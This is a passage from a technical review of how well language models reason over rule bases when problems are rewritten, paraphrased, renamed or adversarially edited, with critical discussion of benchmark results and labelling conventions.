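| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answers nearly every base question correctly but gets all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The percentages imply about 163 failures on rewritten versions. About half of these (80) involve contraposition, and another 54 involve double negation. The failures are spread across 139 families, so most inconsistent families contain only one.

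Gu and Chen conclude that changes to the logic, not the wording, cause the failures. This is true of GPT-5.4-mini, which scores 26.3 points lower on contraposition than on passive voice. The gap is 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does slightly worse on passive voice than on contraposition.

Some items also don't match their labels. In one family, the original question is "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and its "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The original question contains no rule to contrapose. Like many of the others, it can also be answered from general knowledge, unlike the question of whether Erin is smart.

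Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by only 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Setting the models' reasoning effort to "high" helped GPT-5.4-mini much more, raising its contraposition score from 72.4% to 94.5%.

### The quantifier collapse at high effort

GPT-5.4 had the same overall consistency at high reasoning effort as without reasoning, because a large loss cancelled several gains. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, where a question stacks up to three negations, and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, such as concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal. It fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier questions, which concern "all" and "some".

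The reason is that GPT-5.4 replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions at high effort, compared with five without reasoning, and Gu and Chen count all 119 as wrong. The model gave that reply to nearly half of the base questions in this category, so the rewrites cannot be the main cause. Without the quantifier category, consistency at high effort would be 97.7%, compared with 85.7% without reasoning.

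Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution, but some of the questions may instead have disputable answers. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorns are white. Traditional logic and everyday English usually allow the step from "all" to "some". Longer reasoning might bring out this difference and lead a model to answer that nothing follows. Gu and Chen's printed examples come from other categories, so it is unclear whether their quantifier questions depend on this step.

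### Mixed rewrites

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, found much larger effects on longer problems. They generated chains of deductions with three possible answers and rewrote the rules with material implication, double negation or De Morgan's laws, leaving the facts and the question unchanged. A mixed version uses a randomly chosen law for each step of the chain. None of the versions uses contraposition. They also introduced a training method, LoGIST, that gives a model a diagram of each problem's logic.

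The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower on the mixed versions than on the original problems, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another. When the researchers repeated the original problems, the share of changed answers was about 20 points lower. Listing the laws in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the mixed versions from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

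Some of the rewritten English is ambiguous. One rule says that if Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, then she contributes to film preservation. After material implication, it becomes "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history ...". The intended meaning is that either she does neither of the first two things or she contributes. But a reader can also take "it is not the case" to cover the whole sentence, which would mean that she does not contribute and would reverse the correct answer. A careful reader could reject that interpretation, because applying it to the next rule would contradict the fact that Aurora studies cinema. Still, some of the changed answers may come from difficulty with the English rather than the logic.

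### Are the rewritten problems just harder?

Liu and colleagues argue that answers change mainly because the models fail to recognize equivalent structures, not because the rewritten problems are harder. First, answers also differ between two rewritten sets of comparable difficulty. Qwen gave different answers to the mixed and material-implication versions of 19.2% of problems, but changed only 2.6% of its answers when it repeated the originals. Second, the changes between these two sets go both ways. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. The researchers say that if difficulty were responsible, most changes would be from right to wrong.

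The second argument rests on a comparison between two rewritten sets, when each should be compared with the original problems. The difference between gains and losses always equals the change in accuracy, so nearly equal gains and losses show only that o3 was about as accurate on one rewritten set as on the other. Both sets could still be much harder than the original problems.

Comparing the originals with the mixed versions gives the opposite result. The model whose accuracy fell by 20 points changed at most 37.5% of its answers, so gains were at most about 9%, and losses outnumbered them by more than three to one. By Liu and colleagues' own criterion, this points to difficulty.

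The argument from comparable sets has a gap too. The researchers measured random variation only on the original problems, where Qwen is more accurate and presumably more certain. Its answers may vary more on harder problems. At the extreme, if Qwen had a 66.9% chance of success on every mixed problem, two attempts at the same problem would differ in correctness 44% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, but 2.6% is not the right baseline for comparing two rewritten sets. Running each rewritten problem several times would show how much of the 19.2% comes from the change of form.

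The difficulty of a contraposed rule also cannot be clearly separated from a model's failure to recognize that it is equivalent to the original. The contraposed rule is harder to use because it no longer matches the facts, and a model could remove most of that difficulty by converting the rule back to its original form. The results of Liu and colleagues show that these three models often did not do this, whatever the reason.

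### Newer models and reasoning effort

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) find that rewriting problems changes many answers without making the problems harder on average. Each problem describes a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks about the two people at the ends. The rewritten version rewords some statements from the opposite direction, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the sentences.

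GPT-5-mini was right on 70.0% of the original problems and 72.0% of the rewritten ones, but it got exactly one version right in 32.9% of the pairs. In 278 pairs it got only the original right, and in 314 only the rewrite. These counts are close, which is evidence against a difference in difficulty as the main cause, but they don't show how many of the changes came from random variation. If mistakes on the two versions had been independent, even more pairs, about 41%, would have had exactly one right answer.

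Rewriting did make the problems harder for stronger models. Reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Stating every link the other way round lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Expressing the links with negation also made answers less consistent in all four models tested. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both versions of a problem 75.2% of the time with ordinary rewording and 60.2% with negation.

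More reasoning removed nearly all of these failures on lines of 4 to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% at low effort and 99.4% at high effort. At high effort, its accuracy was at least 99.4% on both versions. On a separate set with 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the originals but 65.0% on the rewritten problems. That set also presented the problems differently, so length alone may not explain the drop. A longer line also doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of inference. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single sentence about that person can be enough to answer the question.

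## Paraphrase and changes of vocabulary

Contraposition and merging change the form of a rule. Three other edits change only the words: rewording a sentence, renaming people and attributes, and replacing plausible content with content that contradicts common knowledge.

| Edit | Fact | Rule | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The nail is metal. | If something is metal then it conducts electricity. | The nail conducts electricity. |
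| Rewording | The nail is metal. | Anything metal will conduct electricity. | The nail conducts electricity. |
| Renaming | The janitor is playful. | If someone is playful then they are noisy. | The janitor is noisy. |
| Implausible content | The nail is plastic. | If something is plastic then it conducts electricity. | The nail conducts electricity. |

The statement is True in every row. The last edit replaces "metal" with "plastic", which is logically another renaming. But the new rule conflicts with what a model has learned about plastic from its training text, which could lead it to answer incorrectly. The rule that playful people are noisy creates no such conflict.

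### Paraphrases written by crowdworkers

Clark and colleagues built a paraphrased dataset, ParaRules, from 10,000 theories without negation. They split each theory into rules and groups of facts, with each group describing one person, and asked crowdworkers to rewrite these pieces in their own words. For example, the facts that Alan is blue, rough and young might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." A program then combined the rewritten pieces into about 2,000 new theories with 40,000 questions. The program kept the formula behind each piece, so a solver could still compute the labels. No rewritten piece appears in both the training set and the test set.

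The table compares two RoBERTa models, one trained only on template English with proofs up to depth 5, and the other trained on paraphrases plus template English with proofs up to depth 3.

| Depth of question | Templates only | Templates and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 90.1 |
| All | 66.6 | 98.8 |

The first model had answered 99.2% of four-step questions in template English correctly, so misreading explains its 25.4% better than the length of the proofs does. One misread sentence can break a whole proof, so a moderate difficulty with the English can be mistaken for a severe difficulty with logic. For example, a four-step proof needs at least five sentences, and a model that understood each with probability 0.76 would complete only about 25% of such proofs (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25).

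Training on paraphrases removes most of the errors, which also suggests that the wording was the main obstacle. But the language in ParaRules has limited variety. The program rejected any rewrite that left out a key attribute or added another, so workers could not replace "smart" with "clever". Because the theories contain no negation, a model can also treat every attribute word in a description of Charlie as a fact about him.

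Some labels depend on a loose reading of the text. In one theory, Charlie has green teeth, and the dataset counts this as Charlie being green. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is not strictly justified. A model trained on templates may lose points for rejecting it, and some of the improvement after training on paraphrases may come from learning the dataset's convention.

### Rule bases written by hand

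Clark and colleagues also tested their models on two hand-written rule bases without further training. One is a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly, in two wordings. The other describes electrical circuits, in four versions of increasing complexity. Apart from "is", none of the names, attributes or relations appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Rule base | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 5 |
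|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 1 | 80.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Birds 2 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity 1 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 96.9 |
| Electricity 2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
| Electricity 3 | 80.8 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| Electricity 4 | 91.9 | 97.5 | 76.7 |

The model trained to depth 5 scores above 90% on five of the six variants. These scores are less impressive given that the model trained to depth 0, which labels every unstated fact false, scores between 70% and 92%. On Electricity 4, the depth-0 model scores 15 points higher than the depth-5 model.

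The low score on Electricity 4 probably comes from an unfamiliar form of rule rather than from unfamiliar words, which the model handled well. Clark and colleagues found that almost all the errors involved conclusions of rules whose conditions were not met, particularly when the conclusion was about something other than the subjects of the conditions. For example, one rule is that a current runs through the circuit if the circuit is powered and complete and a wire is conducting. Its conclusion is about the current, while its conditions are about the circuit and the wire. The training generator almost never produced such rules, and it gave each rule at most two conditions, whereas this one has three.

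### Unseen names and attributes

In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) tested renaming on a much larger scale. They took ProofWriter theories with proofs up to depth 3 and made five versions of each, replacing every name with one not found in the original dataset, such as "Paul" or "the shopkeeper". They also made two further test sets, replacing only the attributes in one and both names and attributes in the other.

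"FaiRR: Faithful and Robust Deductive Reasoning over Natural Language" compares a ProofWriter model with a new system, FaiRR. The ProofWriter model reads the whole theory and writes one new conclusion at a time, followed by its proof. FaiRR divides each step among three networks. The first selects a rule, the second selects the facts that the rule needs, and the third writes the conclusion from the selected rule and facts alone. FaiRR adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats the process until the first network signals a stop. A simple program then searches the results for the statement being tested or its negation, and returns Unknown if it finds neither.

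| Test set | ProofWriter | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| New names | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| New attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| Both new | 94.8 | 95.4 |

New names hardly affect ProofWriter's accuracy on questions that need only a lookup, but on three-step questions it falls to 72.7%, compared with 89.8% for FaiRR. In one example, ProofWriter correctly concludes that Chris is quiet from "Chris is blue" and a rule that blue people are quiet. When "Steve is blue" is added, it concludes that Dave is quiet, although the theory doesn't mention Dave. It still gives the rule and the fact about Chris as its proof. "Dave" is one of RuleTaker's standard names, while "Chris" and "Steve" are not, so the model seems to have selected the right sentences and then written a familiar name.

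FaiRR's third network has less opportunity to make this mistake because it receives only the selected sentences, but it is still the weakest part of the system when names change. Retraining it on theories with the new names raised FaiRR's accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. Retraining the rule selector instead raised accuracy to 97.3%, and retraining the fact selector did not help.

FaiRR's modular design does not make it robust to every change of vocabulary. It does slightly worse than ProofWriter on new attributes. Surprisingly, ProofWriter does better when both names and attributes change than when only names do. FaiRR also handles long proofs less well than ProofWriter. When both systems were trained on proofs up to depth 3, FaiRR got 79.2% of five-step questions right and ProofWriter got 96.5%, mainly because FaiRR's rule selector tends to stop too early.

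Neither system handled the crowdworkers' English well without training on it. ProofWriter scored 62.1% on ParaRules and FaiRR scored about the same. Sanyal, Singh and Ren report that FaiRR reached reasonable accuracy after adding only 10% of the ParaRules training data. This supports the view that the paraphrases were difficult mainly because of their wording, since such a small addition is unlikely to have taught the system much new logic.

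### Content that contradicts common knowledge

Simple rewording usually has little effect on general-purpose models. In CRTBench, for instance, putting a question in the passive voice barely reduced GPT-5.4-mini's performance. Implausible content has been more difficult, at least for smaller and older models.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, rewrote the premises of 81 FOLIO problems by hand to violate common sense while keeping the correct answers the same. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, gave both versions to five open models. Bansal and colleagues describe the edits as altering a single predicate or swapping the roles of constants, though the main change in these 81 problems was replacing nouns with implausible ones. Each model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or translated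 the problem into formulas for a theorem prover. The table gives accuracy before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
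| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

Direct answers become much less accurate, while reasoning step by step prevents most of the loss in three of the five models. The prover does not use beliefs about the world, and accuracy with translation changes by at most five points. Still, even on the implausible problems, every model is more accurate when it reasons step by step than when it uses the prover.

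Wu and colleagues chose original problems whose premises GPT-4 judged true and whose correct answers matched GPT-4's prior judgment of the conclusion. These problems were unusually easy to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5 32B got 92.6% of them right that way, compared with 66.2% on FOLIO's full validation set. Part of the drop after rewriting therefore comes from losing the help of common knowledge rather than being misled by it. A third version with neutral or invented words would separate the two effects.

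Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead created implausible premises by inserting a "not". They tested seven models on edited problems from the benchmark LogicBench. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points on average, whether the models reasoned in English or translated the problems into logic. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 68% with step-by-step reasoning and from 84% to 64% with translation.

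Besides changing plausibility, the added "not" reverses the correct answer, so a model that overlooks it will fail even if it has no trouble with implausible claims. The edits also change the balance of answers, since "no" is correct for 340 of the 520 original questions but for only half of the edited ones. The accuracy of a program that always answered "no" would fall from 65% to 50%, a larger drop than the models' average. The results show that the edited problems are harder for these models, but they don't establish that common knowledge is the reason.

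Hoppe and colleagues also tested noise by placing irrelevant sentences before the problem. These were sentences from Wikipedia, logical statements from FOLIO, and tautologies such as "True is not false". Models reasoning in English still scored 73–74% on average, while accuracy with translation fell by 4 to 11 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with translation fell from 84% to 73% when the noise came from FOLIO.

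The translating models often turned the irrelevant sentences into formulas the prover could not parse, and the system then guessed at random. Wikipedia sentences did little harm, apparently because the models left them out. Telling the models about their syntax errors reduced these errors but did not reliably improve accuracy.

Fine-tuning can remove the effect of plausibility on a narrow task. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small models to judge syllogisms, arguments such as "All birds can swim; eagles are birds; so eagles can swim". Their training data included implausible claims, nonsense words and rephrased sentences. The models judged every syllogism in the English test correctly, whether or not its content was plausible. Their accuracy was 89.1% on a harder test with irrelevant premises and 12 languages.

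The training data was built from all 256 traditional forms of syllogism, so the models only had to recognize a known form in new words. Rule bases can combine rules in far more ways. For the same competition, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that combines 4-billion-parameter language models with a prover. The system reached about 95% on most of the tests, so translation can be accurate when the arguments are this simple.

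### When a synonym breaks a proof

Changing "smart" to "intelligent" in a fact can break a proof because the fact no longer matches the rule, as in the earlier example about Mark and John. Adding the rule "If someone is intelligent then they are smart" restores the proof. The theory also needs the reverse rule to make the two words interchangeable.

Replacing "smart" with "intelligent" everywhere, including in the statement, is only a renaming, so it is safe as long as the new word does not already occur in the theory. In RuleTaker, "kind" and "nice" are separate attributes, so changing every "kind" to "nice" could merge the two and create new proofs. FaiRR's list of new attributes includes both "funny" and "hilarious", and its labels are also assigned as if the two were unrelated.

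The same problem arises when a language model translates a problem for a prover. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another. Because no formula states that a cute dog is a dog, the prover returns "Uncertain" for a question that any reader could answer.

Some systems supply the missing links between words themselves. *LangPro* (2017) describes a prover that takes relations between words from the dictionary database WordNet but does not work out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Since "cold" can mean both chilly and unfriendly, for example, such a prover may connect unrelated sentences. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021) proposes letting a rule match similar wording, with a score between 0 and 1 for each match. This allows an educated guess when no exact proof exists, but the guess lacks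 the certainty of a proof.

Adding the rule "intelligent people are smart" to the theory also settles the correct label, because the conclusion then follows whether or not the two words are treated as synonyms. Without the rule, a model that treats them as synonyms can be marked wrong under the solver labels that Gaskell and colleagues used for synonym attacks.

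## Deleted sentences, contradictions and automatic search for breaking edits

Most of the edits described so far follow fixed procedures that don't depend on the model being tested. Gaskell and colleagues instead trained one model to choose edits that make another model fail. Their method, LAVA, made a RoBERTa model fail on 28.6% of RuleTaker problems, although it had answered 99.3% of the unedited problems correctly.

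### How LAVA learns to choose edits

The model under attack is the victim, and the model that chooses the edits is the attacker. The attacker can combine three kinds of edit:

- It can negate the statement, so that "Dave is not big" becomes "Dave is big".
- It can delete sentences from the theory.
- It can replace a fact with a rule that yields it from other facts. In a theory where Fiona is round, for example, "Dave is big" might become "If Fiona is round then Dave is big".

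The replacement does not change which conclusions are provable, as long as the theory still proves the conditions of the new rule. If another edit deletes "Fiona is round", the new rule no longer proves that Dave is big.

One round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker, itself a neural language model, reads the statement and the theory and gives each possible edit a probability. A theory of N sentences needs 2N + 1 probabilities: one for deleting each sentence, one for replacing each sentence, and one for negating the statement.
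2. A program draws edits according to these probabilities and applies them to the English text and to the formulas behind it.
3. A solver works out the correct label of the edited problem.
4. The victim answers the edited problem.
5. The attacker's probabilities shift toward edits that made the victim more confident in a wrong answer.

The attacker is trained to maximize

L = Σ p_A(q′, c′) · log p_V(ŷ | q′, c′),

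where q′ and c′ are the edited statement and theory, p_A is the probability that the attacker makes those edits, and p_V is the probability that the victim gives the wrong answer ŷ. A method called REINFORCE compares each result with a running average of recent ones. Suppose that average is −3. An edit after which the victim gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 scores log 0.9 ≈ −0.1, well above average, so it becomes more likely. If the victim gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.01, the score is about −4.6, and the edit becomes less likely. The victim itself does not change, and the attacker needs only its output probabilities.

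The solver has to be part of the training loop because the form of a deletion doesn't show whether it changes the label. With the old labels, the attacker could score highly by breaking a proof, because the victim's correct new answer would count as an error. Fewer than 2% of the edited theories contain circular negation, for which the solver gives no answer. Gaskell and colleagues count these as failed attacks.

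They also limited each attack to three deletions and three replacements. In early experiments without a limit, the attacker often changed most of the theory. It fooled the victim easily, but the victim might have failed only because the text no longer resembled its training data.

### One attack worked by hand

Gaskell and colleagues print one successful attack, drawn at random. The original theory has seven facts and six rules, and the statement is "Dave is not big". The attack changes the statement and six of the facts:

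| Original sentence | After the attack |
|---|---|
| Statement: Dave is not big. | Statement: Dave is big. |
| Dave is big. | If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big. |
| Dave is smart. | If Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry then Dave is smart. |
| Erin is big. | If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big. |
| Charlie is furry. | Deleted |
| Charlie is blue. | Deleted |
| Fiona is round. | Deleted |
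| Fiona is blue. | Unchanged |

The six original rules stay the same. They apply to everybody, and in shortened form, with → for "if ... then", they are:

- red → smart
- smart → furry
- furry and smart → nice
- nice and red → furry
- nice and furry → big
- round → red

The original theory gives two proofs that Dave is big. One is a directly stated fact. The other starts from Dave being smart, which makes him furry, then nice, then big. "Dave is not big" is therefore False, and the victim model answered correctly.

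After the attack, the only remaining fact is "Fiona is blue". It satisfies one condition of the new rule about Dave being smart, but that rule also requires Charlie to be furry, which nothing proves. No other rule applies, so forward inference stops at once. "Dave is big" has no proof and is therefore False under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, but the victim model answered True.

The correct label is False both before and after the attack, because negating the statement and destroying both proofs cancel out. The victim would have been right if it had repeated its old answer, but it responded to the change in the statement and not to the loss of the proofs.

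### How often the attacks succeed

The next table gives success rates against RoBERTa-large on RuleTaker's 20,192 test problems. The overlap column measures how many sentences the original and edited problems share. The figures for HotFlip and TextFooler, the two synonym-swapping attacks, use labels recomputed by a solver.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Sentence overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.1 | 88.9 |
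| Random choice among LAVA's edits | 10.4 | 66.9 |
| Random choice, favoring sentences that share words with the statement | 12.1 | 65.3 |
| HotFlip | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| LAVA without deletions | 10.0 | 74.3 |
| LAVA without replacements | 10.9 | 80.3 |
| LAVA without negated statements | 25.1 | 68.4 |
| LAVA | 28.6 | 67.6 |

The random attack is the fairest comparison for LAVA because it uses the same kinds of edit and changes about as much text. Random edits raise the victim model's error rate from 0.7% to about 10%, and learning where to edit adds another 18 percentage points. The synonym attacks change much less of each problem, so their lower success rates don't show that they are worse at finding weaknesses.

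Negating the statement adds only 3.5 points. Deletion and replacement are far more effective together than apart, since LAVA does no better than random choice if either one is removed. The worked attack suggests that this is because replacement makes a conclusion depend on additional facts, and deletion then removes those facts while the words of the conclusion stay in the theory.

The success rate rises to 47% (49% elsewhere in the paper) when the attacker makes 16 attempts at each problem and keeps the most successful one. If each attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once on more than 99% of problems. Attempts on the same problem evidently tend to succeed or fail together, either because the attacker keeps proposing similar edits or because some problems are hard to break.

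Gaskell and colleagues also attacked two smaller models, RoBERTa-base and DistilRoBERTa. They describe these models as easier targets because the attacks succeed more often, but the accuracy figures do not match that description.

| Victim | Unedited problems (%) | After LAVA's edits (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.3 | 71.4 | 27.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 97.9 | 69.9 | 28.0 |
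| DistilRoBERTa | 75.7 | 47.5 | 28.2 |

The attacks lowered the accuracy of all three victim models by almost the same number of points. DistilRoBERTa's higher failure rate of 52.5% comes from its lower accuracy before the attack.

Of the LAVA attacks that fooled RoBERTa-large, 84.4% also fooled RoBERTa-base, compared with 64.6% for TextFooler and 55.1% for HotFlip. In the other direction, 80.2% of LAVA's successful attacks transferred. The weaknesses LAVA exploits are therefore not all specific to one trained model. But the two models are closely related and were trained on the same dataset, so the shared weaknesses could come from the RuleTaker data, from this family of models, or from both.

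### Longer proofs are easier to break

Gaskell and colleagues group the results by proof length, which counts the sentences of the theory used in the proof.

| Proof length | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 30.0 |
| 3 or more | 47.4 |

A length of zero means that the statement matches no fact and no rule's head. Problems of this length make up 20% of the test set, and LAVA cannot break them because none of its edits can connect the statement to the theory. On the other 80%, its average success rate is about 36%.

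The researchers attribute the rise in success rates to longer proofs being harder for the victim. Longer proofs also give the attacker more sentences to delete, and each deletion can change the label. The success rates fit both explanations. Comparing the victim's accuracy at each proof length after exactly one proof-breaking deletion would help separate them.

### Two ways the victim goes wrong

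By reading successful attacks, Gaskell and colleagues found two common failures. They do not report how often each occurs.

In the first, the statement appears as a condition in a rule, and the victim answers as if the theory had established it. In the worked attack, "Dave is big" is only a condition of the new rule about Erin, so the rule gives no reason to think that he is big. LAVA can create such rules whenever it replaces a fact.

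The second failure occurs when the attacker deletes a fact that a long proof starts from. The label changes, but the victim keeps its old answer. For example, say the rules are that people who are both kind and cold are quiet, and that quiet people are smart. If the attacker deletes "Erin is cold", the rules still seem to lead to "Erin is smart", but the first rule no longer applies to her. Gaskell and colleagues think the victim searches backward from the statement and stops before reaching the facts. A model that checked only whether suitable rules exist, without following them in any order, would make the same mistake.

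This second failure resembles the missed Unknown answers in RobustLR, where models also accepted conclusions when the theory did not establish their conditions. RuleTaker has no Unknown label, so underusing that label cannot explain the victim's errors here.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. Clark and colleagues tested whether their RuleTaker model could identify the facts that an answer depends on. It reached an F1 of 94% and identified them perfectly for over 70% of questions, so its answer should change when one of those facts is deleted. But it made at least one mistake on up to 30% of questions, and an attacker that selects its deletions can concentrate on such cases. LAVA also inserts new rules before it deletes their conditions, which creates theories unlike those in the original test set.

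Gaskell and colleagues conclude that shortcuts play only a minor role, because otherwise the victim would fail more often. LAVA's success rate of 28.6% is weak support for this, since LAVA can exploit only weaknesses that its three edits can trigger. The researchers also report that the victim has trouble working out whom words such as "someone" and "they" refer to, and confuses "If someone is happy then they like John" with "If someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA cannot exploit this weakness because its new rules always name individuals.

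Gaskell and colleagues also used the successful attacks as extra training data, which made the victims more accurate on edited problems.

### Deleting a rule or adding a contradiction

LAVA combines several edits in one attack, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Bao and colleagues tested deletions and contradictions separately, using theories built from the template about Anne. The base theory states that Anne is green or blue and has six rules:

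- If someone is green then they are cold.
- If someone is blue then they are cold.
- If someone is cold then they are rough.
- If someone is rough then they are young.
- If someone is young then they are cold.
- If someone is young then they are nice.

All four statements, that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, are True. The fifth rule is redundant because the rest of the theory proves that Anne is cold. Deleting any rule on the main chain removes at least one conclusion, which then counts as False under the closed-world assumption. Adding the fact "Anne is not cold or not nice" creates a contradiction because the theory proves that she is both cold and nice.

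The table compares three fine-tuned models with an imaginary program that always answers True. The program's score for essential deletion assumes that the deleted rule is "If someone is cold then they are rough" and that each question counts separately.

| Edit | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Redundant rule deleted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
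| Essential rule deleted | 0.295 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction added | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Bao and colleagues call the failure "logic inertia" and describe it as continuing to deduce after the premises become incomplete or contradictory. But a program that always answers True gets almost the same scores without deducing anything. Deleting the rule from cold to rough leaves only "Anne is cold" True, so this program gets one question in four right. The perfect scores on unedited theories aren't evidence of deduction either, because every correct answer there is True.

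The comparison depends on how accuracy is counted. If an instance counted as correct only when all four answers were right, the always-True program would score 0 after an essential deletion, not 0.25. Two models scored exactly 0.250, which is what they would score if each question were counted separately and both always answered True. Under all-or-nothing scoring, both would have to solve exactly a quarter of the instances.

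Always answering True does not fully explain the results. BERT scored slightly above 0.25 on essential deletions, and Qwen2 dropped to 0.645 when the researchers combined several equivalence rewrites. Qwen2 therefore responded to some changes in the theory that should not have affected its answers.

### What the score of zero measures

After adding the contradiction, Bao and colleagues label all four statements False. Under what they call a conservative strategy, reasoning stops once the premises conflict, and every query about them counts as False. This is a convention of the benchmark that a model would not learn from the unedited theories.

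The convention also means that a program that always answered False would score 1.000 on the contradictions. Bao and colleagues report that one of the models they trained answered False to nearly everything. It scored 0.690 on contradictions but only 0.263 on unedited theories. A high score on contradictions therefore means little unless the same model also does well on consistent theories.

A score of zero shows that the models' answers were not random. Guessing between two answers would get about half of the questions right, and all four questions about a theory right about 6% of the time. The models may still have detected the conflict and answered True because the original rules support that answer.

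RuleTaker does not define the correct label for an inconsistent theory, because its generator discards such theories. RobustLR's edits also avoid this problem, by replacing a fact with its negation instead of stating both.

### Four readings of the same contradiction

In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, a principle called explosion. The theory about Anne shows how this works:

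1. The original fact and rules prove that Anne is cold and nice.
2. The added fact says that she is not cold or not nice. Since she is cold, she is not nice.
3. Because Anne is nice, "Anne is nice or Gary is round" is true.
4. Because Anne is not nice, the other half of that sentence must hold, so Gary is round.

The same steps would prove that Gary is not round, or any other statement. Each of the four statements about Anne therefore follows, and so does its negation. In classical logic, answering True is not an error, but answering False is equally well supported.

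Few people would accept that a contradiction about Anne proves something about Gary. Paraconsistent logics are designed to let a theory contain a contradiction without implying every statement. Bao and colleagues mention these logics, along with systems that give some premises priority over others, but treat both as out of scope.

The correct answers depend on how the reader resolves the contradiction. Trusting the original theory over the added fact makes all four statements True. A more cautious reader might accept only what follows no matter which of the conflicting sentences is wrong. The conflict involves every sentence except the redundant rule, and dropping any one of these seven sentences removes it. If the added fact is dropped, Anne is cold. If the rule that green people are cold is dropped instead, she is not cold, because the remaining sentences imply that if she were cold she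 would also be nice, which the added fact rules out. The cautious answer to whether Anne is cold is therefore Unknown, and the same comparison gives Unknown for the other three statements.

| Reading | The four statements about Anne |
|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues' convention | False |
| Classical logic | Each follows, and so does its negation |
| Priority for the original theory | True |
| Only what survives dropping any one conflicting sentence | Unknown |

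A model that always answers True scores zero under the first reading and full marks under the third. The test can measure whether a model follows a stated convention, but it cannot show that answering True is a logical mistake.

### Contradictions in a chain of rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, use a different label for the same kind of theory. They tested sixteen open models on chains of rules linking meaningless symbols, with True, False and Indeterminate as the possible answers. One part of the test varies the chain's length from 1 to 128 steps. Another adds as many as 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain.

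The contradiction part uses a five-step chain. Each problem gives X₀ as a fact, along with rules leading from X₀ to X₁ and so on up to X₅. An extra sentence negates X₂, and the question is whether X₅ is true. The first two steps of the chain prove X₂, so the premises conflict. The contradiction concerns X₂ instead of X₅ so that a model cannot find it just by comparing the extra sentence with the question. The correct label is Indeterminate, so a model following Bao and colleagues' convention would get every problem wrong.

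Most models handled long chains well, and all seven instruction-tuned models, which had to answer briefly, solved every 128-step problem. On the contradictions, six of them scored 0%, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, got one problem out of 320 right.

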